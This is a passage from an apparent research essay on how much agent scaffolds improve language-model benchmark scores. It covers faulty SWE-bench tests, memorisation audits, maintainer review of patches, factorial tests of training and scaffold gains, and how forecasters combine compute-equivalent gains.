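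The low scores for ReAct are more consistent, since all three models did worst with it. Across the models, there were 15 cases where the best scaffold solved a task that the worst one missed, and 5 cases of the reverse. If these 20 results were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the evidence is weaker than that, because the models attempted the same tasks and the best and worst scaffolds were chosen after the fact. If anything, the table supports a general difference between scaffolds more than an interaction.

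### Whether weaker or stronger models gain more

The same paper includes an extreme case of a scaffold helping weak models. The task is to collect records from an unreliable data source. One scaffold retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the result, while the other leaves all of this to the model. With the first scaffold, all seven models got a perfect score. With the second, four still did, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The first scaffold therefore helped only the three weaker models, because it does work that the other four could already do themselves.

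Suri, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeScout* larger gains for weaker agents on SWE-bench Verified. CodeScout rewrites the issue before the agent starts. A model first uses a map of the codebase to pick up to 15 files, classes or functions that look relevant. It then analyses the code of each one and discards any that are irrelevant. Finally, it writes a longer description of the issue with steps to reproduce the bug, places to look and possible fixes. The agent's scaffold stays the same.

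The gains were broadly consistent over three models and three scaffolds, which is evidence that some improvements do carry over. To see who gains most, Suri and colleagues also let one model write the descriptions and another run the agent. The table gives the number of issues resolved out of 500 in SWE-agent, and the change with each writer:

| Model running the agent | Original issue | DeepSeek R1 writes | Qwen3 Coder writes | GPT-5-mini writes |
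| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 108 | +17 | +56 | +24 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 183 | +11 | +26 | +7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | +2 | +13 | +15 |

DeepSeek R1, the weakest agent, gains the most whichever model writes the descriptions. But when each model writes its own, the gains are 17, 26 and 15 issues, so the middle model gains the most. A separate test of the same setup gave 11, 24 and 15. DeepSeek R1's baseline was 114 in that test and 108 in this one, so differences of a few issues mean little.

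The gain of 56 issues also comes from adding a second model. DeepSeek R1 resolved 164 issues with descriptions from Qwen3 Coder, which resolved 183 by itself without CodeScout. Counting the gain as extra training compute for DeepSeek R1 would credit it with work that a better model did.

Some earlier techniques helped stronger models more. Reflexion added 11 points for GPT-4 on HumanEval and nothing for StarChat-beta. LDB added 9 points for GPT-3.5 and less than 1 for StarCoder. Davidson and colleagues noted the same tendency in step-by-step prompting.

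These results are compatible if the gain depends on both how often a model fails without help and how often it can use the help. StarChat-beta failed most HumanEval problems, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it apparently could not write good enough tests and reflections to benefit. A strong model can use almost any help but seldom needs it. In this invented example, the gain is the share of tasks the model fails multiplied by the share of those failures that the scaffold fixes:

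| Model | Fails alone | Failures the scaffold fixes | Gain | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points | 10% → 14.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15 points | 50% → 65% |
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 6 points | 90% → 96% |

Measured in points, the middle model gains most, so someone who tested only the weak and middle models would conclude that stronger models gain more, while someone who tested only the middle and strong models would conclude that they gain less. Measured by the odds of success, the gain increases with the model's strength. The odds rise by a factor of 1.5 for the weak model, 1.9 for the middle one and 2.7 for the strong one.

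The gain also depends on the type of scaffold. A scaffold that does part of the task, or passes on a better model's analysis, requires little skill from the model and should help weak models most. One that returns error messages for the model to learn from should help only models that can interpret them. This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require running one scaffold on models from very weak to very strong, with any helper model held fixed. If it is right, the CEG would rise and then fall as models improve, which is another reason not to apply a CEG measured at a single scale to other models.

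### Faulty tests and remembered solutions

Even a gain that appears with every model may not be a gain in capability, because a benchmark can reject good answers and accept bad ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified issues that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). Those 82 issues make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only issues that a strong model had trouble with.

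The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited issues, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. In one issue, the tests import a function whose name, `get_annotation`, isn't in the issue description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue text for certain tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could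 have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest examples for this. The test shows that some memorisation happened, but it doesn't measure how many points memorisation adds to a score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers found strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so limited that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose limited tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

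The best public score on Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI counts them, a system that solved only the others would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be complete, correct solutions, but others may come from limited tests, lucky guesses or memory.

### Changes that pass the tests but not a review

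A patch can also pass good tests but be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but a few of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for not fixing the issue.

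Reviewers also reject good work, so METR included 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, which METR used as its baseline. If they would accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

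METR says it is not claiming that this is a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting and other ways of drawing out the models' abilities could fix many of the problems. A better scaffold might do this, for example by having the model check its patch against the project's style guide.

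METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of them. But with so few issues, the true rate could be between near zero and about 19%. OpenAI also selected issues that a model kept failing, and it judged the tests and descriptions rather than particular patches, so it could find a test too strict even if every patch submitted so far was wrong for another reason.

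### How these faults could distort a scaffold's gain

Tests that reject correct fixes usually make a scaffold's gain look smaller than it is. If the tests for 16% of the issues reject every correct fix, a scaffold that solves an additional 10% of the issues, spread evenly, will appear to gain only 8.4 percentage points. The 45 long issues that Zhang and colleagues used probably include some that OpenAI found faulty, so all their scores may be too low and the gaps between scaffolds too small. Such tests can also inflate the gain of a scaffold that submits several answers, because one answer may happen to use the function name the tests expect.

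Limited tests mostly inflate gains, especially for scaffolds that try many patches, as with the short test suites on HumanEval.

Memorisation can hide a scaffold's gain, as on HumanEval, or inflate it. A scaffold may prompt the model to recall a solution by showing it a file path or the surrounding code. CodeScout could also pass a remembered fix from one model to another, because its descriptions include suggested fixes. Suri and colleagues tested CodeScout on SWE-bench Verified, so some of DeepSeek R1's gain might come from solutions that Qwen3 Coder had seen in training. Their results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

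Maintainer review matters most for scaffolds that work towards passing tests. Suppose a scaffold raises the share of patches that pass from 60% to 70%, but the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept falls from 50% to 43%. The test score rises by 10 points, but the share of all patches that a maintainer would accept stays at about 30%. Conversely, if a scaffold improved code quality, the test score would not measure that benefit.

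None of these studies measures such effects directly. METR used only one scaffold, and OpenAI audited tasks and models without comparing scaffolds. The scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues comes closest, because it used a repaired version of Pro. Running the same combinations on the original tasks would show how much the faults distorted the gaps. Maintainer review still needs an experiment that runs one model in two scaffolds and has maintainers judge the patches without knowing which scaffold produced each one.

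## Whether scaffold gains can be combined with other gains

A forecaster who counts a scaffold's gain as effective compute multiplies it by the gains from larger training runs and better training methods. Even if the gain is real for the original model, the total is right only if the scaffold helps a better-trained model just as much.

### The factorial test

To check this, researchers can run a factorial test, which measures a system with neither improvement, with each one alone, and with both. In this invented example, tenfold training compute adds 20 points:

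| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old training method | 40% | 50% |
| New training method | 54% | 64% if the gains multiply |

The scaffold alone adds 10 points (a CEG of 3.2), and the training method alone adds 14 points (a CEG of 5). With log-linear scaling, multiplying CEGs is the same as adding points, so their product of 16 corresponds to 24 points. If the system with both improvements scored only 56%, the joint CEG would be 6.3, and the scaffold's CEG would be only 1.3 for a developer who already used the new training method.

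Measuring improvements one after another doesn't test whether gains measured separately can be multiplied. Davidson and colleagues give InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 3,900. They multiply 30 for training on human demonstrations by 130 for further training on human preferences. This works because the 130 is the gain over a model already trained on demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much preference training would add alone.

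Davidson and colleagues suspected that several techniques used together on the same task have a much lower compute-equivalent gain (CEG) than the product of their individual CEGs, partly because that product soon becomes implausibly large. They could not test this because few papers reported both individual and combined results.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured post-training and scaffolds in sequence. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. METR built four scaffolds:

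- The basic one lets the model run shell commands and Python.
- The chat version uses OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" version adds tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images.
- The last version also generates eight possible actions at every step and takes the one that a reward model rates highest. METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

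| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | All tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points (the rounded scores differ by 25). METR's better scaffolds added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The 20% that Aschenbrenner cites from this experiment is probably the score for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. If so, about half of the rise from 20% to 38% came from OpenAI's further training rather than METR's scaffolds.

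METR compared the gains from post-training and scaffolding with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. Post-training gained about as much as that step, and the scaffold improvements gained about a third as much. If the step is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, the scaffold's CEG is 10^(8/26), or about 2. If it is equivalent to a 67-fold increase, the upper end of the range considered earlier, the CEG is about 3.6. The 8-point scaffold gain could also be due to chance, so a CEG of 1 is possible.

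The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a rough measure because the models differ in more than compute. METR also developed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5. It warns that this may exaggerate the gap, which would make the other gains look too small in comparison.

Question answering and reasoning tasks make up about 61% of the weight, so the result is only partly about coding. METR kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved something in them, which may inflate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, so the 5% may be too low. But METR did not try many obvious techniques and expected that substantial gains remained.

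METR never tested the elaborate scaffold on GPT-4 without post-training, so the experiment lacks one of the four conditions. It therefore can't show whether the scaffold would have added more than 8 points before post-training, or less because the model could not yet follow instructions. METR tentatively concludes that it is hard to get large gains from a model that a developer has already trained competently for agent work.

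### Later tests with all four conditions

Chen (2026), in *Beyond Weight Updates*, ran a full factorial test on coding and office tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the model's weights, and an automatic search improved the scaffold. In the search, a model read records of failed runs and proposed changes to prompts, tool descriptions and worked examples. The last column shows the score that both improvements together would give if their gains were additive.

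| Benchmark | Neither | Trained weights | Improved scaffold | Both | Both, if gains added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31% | 52% | 48% | 61% | 69% |
| OfficeBench | 28% | 49% | 51% | 63% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench | 35% | 55% | 46% | 64% | 66% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two gains are 21 and 17 points separately but 30 points together, rather than the 38 expected from adding them. If tenfold compute adds 20 points, the separate compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are 11 and 7. Their product is 79, but the joint CEG is only 32. Multiplying the odds predicts a score of 69%, the same as adding the points, so the shortfall doesn't come from using percentage points.

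The evidence is weak, though. Chen used 200 SWE-bench issues and one training run per condition. If the four scores are independent, the 8-point shortfall has a standard error of about 7 points. Chen also names different base models in different parts of the paper, which leaves some doubt about which one produced the scores. Still, the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains on all three benchmarks, which is consistent with Chen's explanation that training and scaffolds partly fix the same mistakes.

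Chen also appears to have used the same improved scaffold with both versions of the model. A scaffold designed for the trained model might have done better. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of adjustment by alternating between training a small model and searching for a better scaffold. Alternating scored 9.2 points higher on maths problems than finishing all the training before starting the search, and 5.3 points higher on questions that required searching Wikipedia.

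In the maths experiment, training and scaffold search together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. Searching for a better scaffold barely helped the original model, but it did help after a small amount of training. The alternating method beat both training alone and scaffold search alone by more than 7 points in all three domains.

*Humains-Junior* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Phi-3.5-instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions. It tested the model with and without fine-tuning, and with and without a scaffold that structures the model's reasoning. The model benefited from the scaffold only after fine-tuning, which fits the earlier results in which weak models could not use a scaffold. The joint gain can therefore be larger than the product of the separate gains if training teaches the model to use the scaffold, or smaller if training teaches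 it to do without the scaffold.

Many other papers omit a condition needed to tell whether scaffold gains overlap with other gains. In *SIA* (2026), an open-weight model scored 13.5% on a legal benchmark in its initial scaffold, 50.0% in an improved one, and 70.1% after weight updates as well. The paper doesn't report the updated model's score in the initial scaffold.

### How training absorbs a scaffold's gain

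Scaffolds such as Reflexion made models test their code and try again. Developers can also train a model to do this by rewarding it for finding and fixing its own mistakes. The trained model then plans, tests and retries in a simple loop, so a scaffold that prompts it to do so adds little. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 may be examples of this on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) looked for this effect on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. The study held the model, hardware and time budget fixed and added scaffold features one at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of sending its answers to a program that ran them. Once the model could do this, four ways of searching for solutions gave statistically indistinguishable results.

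They then let GLM 5.2 work in a single 24-hour session with a few simple tools. It won a medal in 55.7% of attempts. Adding helper agents gave 45.2%, and running three sessions in parallel gave 52.4%. When the parallel sessions could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. The sessions shared one machine, so competition for hardware may explain part of the drop.

Brilliantov and colleagues found that the single session also matched or beat four elaborate open-source systems with every frontier model they tested. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of those systems had a higher average, though the confidence intervals for the medal rate overlapped. The researchers suggest that training models as coding agents now substitutes for much of the scaffold. They also cite a study by Sghaier and colleagues, which found no significant improvement on SWE-bench across 35 releases of coding scaffolds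 when the model was held fixed.

This evidence for absorption is indirect, because it mostly compares different models instead of one model before and after training. Comparing versions of DeepSeek V4 comes closer to that, and the later versions gained more from running code than the preview versions did. Further training may therefore have made this basic part of the scaffold more valuable, even as planning and search features became less useful.

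Developers may also train a model inside one scaffold. The model learns that scaffold's commands and message formats, and may do worse in others. A comparison between scaffolds then partly measures how well each one matches the model's training, so the gain comes from the scaffold and the model together.

A scaffold that slightly lowers one model's score can lower a poorly matched model's score much more. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, used one scaffold with two versions of a model on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. The scaffold lowered the earlier version's success rate from 82.5% to 78.5% and the later version's from 48.0% to 31.0%. One task was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Without the scaffold, the later version finished in 14 turns. With it, a bug kept the scaffold from recording that the sponge was clean, and the later version followed instructions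 to clean the sponge again until it ran out of turns. The earlier version completed the task despite the bug.

This is mismatch rather than absorption. The later version was also much worse without the scaffold, so it had not learned to do the scaffold's work itself.

### Strong models that still gain

Better training is still far from replacing scaffolds. *HarnessX* (2026) improved scaffolds automatically and raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified by 18.1 points, from 45.5% to 63.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, gained 18.2 points. If better training made scaffolds redundant, GPT-5.4 should have gained much less than Qwen3.5-9B.

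However, GPT-5.4's starting score in *HarnessX* was surprisingly low, given that it resolved 59.1% of the public SWE-bench Pro issues in mini-SWE-agent. The initial scaffold may have been weak, or the issues unusually hard. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the test used 55 issues and that the final scaffold resolved only ten more than the initial one. The 63.6% is also the best score from several rounds, and two rounds later the score had fallen to 50.9%.

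*Orchestra-o1* (2026) tested GPT-5 on tasks that involve several kinds of media. GPT-5 scored 53.9% as a ReAct agent and 72.8% with the same tools in a scaffold that divides the work among specialised agents. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.5% to 26.3%, so the stronger model gained more points.

The largest recent gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter scaffold. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

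A 37-point gap for one of the strongest models available is clear evidence that context management can still matter a great deal. It doesn't show that the gain multiplies with better training, because testing that would require an earlier model's scores in both scaffolds. If OpenAI trained Astra to use these features, part of the gap may also arise because the Standard scaffold suits the model poorly. A score of 99.9% has no meaningful CEG, because a larger model could score almost no higher.

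### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying can also count scaffold gains twice when an estimate of algorithmic progress already includes scaffolds. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you* quotes a definition from Epoch researchers, in which effective compute is the increase in scale needed to match a given performance "absent innovation". That definition leaves open whether a scaffold counts as an innovation. In practice, that depends on how researchers measured performance.

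Some estimates are based on how well models predict text, which involves no tools or retries, so these estimates leave scaffolds out. Estimates based on agent benchmarks include scaffolds, because every score on such a benchmark comes from a model in a scaffold.

Suppose a new model in a new scaffold scores 20 points higher than an old model in an old scaffold, with the same training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, a forecaster would estimate that software has improved by a factor of 10. If 6 of the points came from the scaffold, the scaffold accounts for a factor of 2 and better training for the remaining factor of 5. Someone who multiplies the 10 by another 2 for scaffolds gets 20, which counts the scaffold twice.

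If developers train a scaffold's behaviour into the next year's models, a forecaster may also count the gain twice, once for the scaffold and once for the new training method.

In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, lists a rate of about 10x a year for post-training enhancements. He says this rate should count only to the extent that other estimates leave those enhancements out. His best guess for all software progress is only 6.3x a year, so he must have given the 10x figure little weight.

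Lifland also reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI informally attributes about half of AI progress to software, compared with 35% on Epoch's website. As Lifland understands it, the estimates differ mainly because of post-training enhancements. Adding a scaffold multiplier to Ho's estimate would therefore count some gains twice.

### One total for all enhancements

The 10x figure comes from *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 paper by Lifland, Becker and Campos. They wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model could become as people found better ways to use it. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks.

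They estimated a CEG for each technique on an "average task", then combined similar techniques into five categories. LATS, for example, had estimates of about 20 on HumanEval and 400 on HotpotQA, and they used 20. To combine it with earlier scaffolds, which together had a CEG of 7, they calculated 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44. The exponent of 0.4 is their guess at how much the earlier scaffolds add to LATS.

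To combine the categories, they sorted them from largest to smallest and used this formula:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is a "composability constant", which they set to 0.6. If M were 1, the CEGs would simply multiply. If it were 0, only the largest would count. Applying the formula to their latest category totals gives:

| Category | CEG alone | Exponent | Factor in the total |
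| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better fine-tuning data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolds | 44 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The total is about 46,000, while multiplying the CEGs directly would give about 860 million. Scaffolds alone have a CEG of 44, but leaving them out of the combination, which moves tools up one place, lowers the total by a factor of only 1.8.

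Lifland and colleagues estimated that the total had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. The rate ranges from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year if M is 0.3 to 1.6 if M is 0.8. Nobody had measured M, so the forecast depends heavily on a guess at a value that a factorial test would measure.

They found one case that seemed to support the gains multiplying fully. On HotpotQA, they estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both, slightly more than the product of 1,600. But the scores for the two LATS estimates differ by 10 points, the same as the gap between the two versions of LATS described earlier, which scored 61% and 71%. Both of those versions can look things up as ReAct does. If the estimates are based on those two scores, there is no result for LATS without ReAct, and the close match with the product is a coincidence.

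Lifland and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses in their work. Their "average task" is not well defined, many of the inputs are quick guesses, and the trend includes growth in inference compute. They estimate that LATS uses about 168 times the compute of a single answer, above the 100-fold limit in their own definition of an enhancement. They also doubt that gains can accumulate forever on one model, since no scaffold would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommend that future work measure performance directly and rely less on CEGs.

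### A safety buffer, or a separate entry

Deciding whether a model is safe to release doesn't necessarily require a combined multiplier. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which could make a model more capable without a larger training run.

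The policy allowed for later improvements through a safety buffer, which triggers precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that usually failed could therefore trigger the precautions, in case a better scaffold later made it reliable.

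A buffer avoids the need to multiply gains, but someone still has to choose its size. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform such margins, but an uncertain 8-point gain on one set of tasks is weak evidence. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can block dangerous enhancements. The developer can't do this if the model's weights are public or stolen. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

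Forecasters can avoid a combined multiplier by counting scaffold gains separately, much as Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his totals. Lifland and colleagues describe three trends that would make this possible: new models with fixed enhancements, new enhancements on a fixed model, and the best available combination. For coding agents, running successive models in mini-SWE-agent would give the first trend, and running one model in successive scaffolds would give the second.

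The trend in the best combinations already includes any overlap between the gains from better models and better scaffolds, so a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing M. Comparing it with the trend for a fixed scaffold shows how much scaffolds add as models improve. These entries are in points on a particular benchmark at a stated inference budget, so a forecaster can't use them directly in a forecast based on effective compute. Converting them would again require a reliable CEG and a factorial test.
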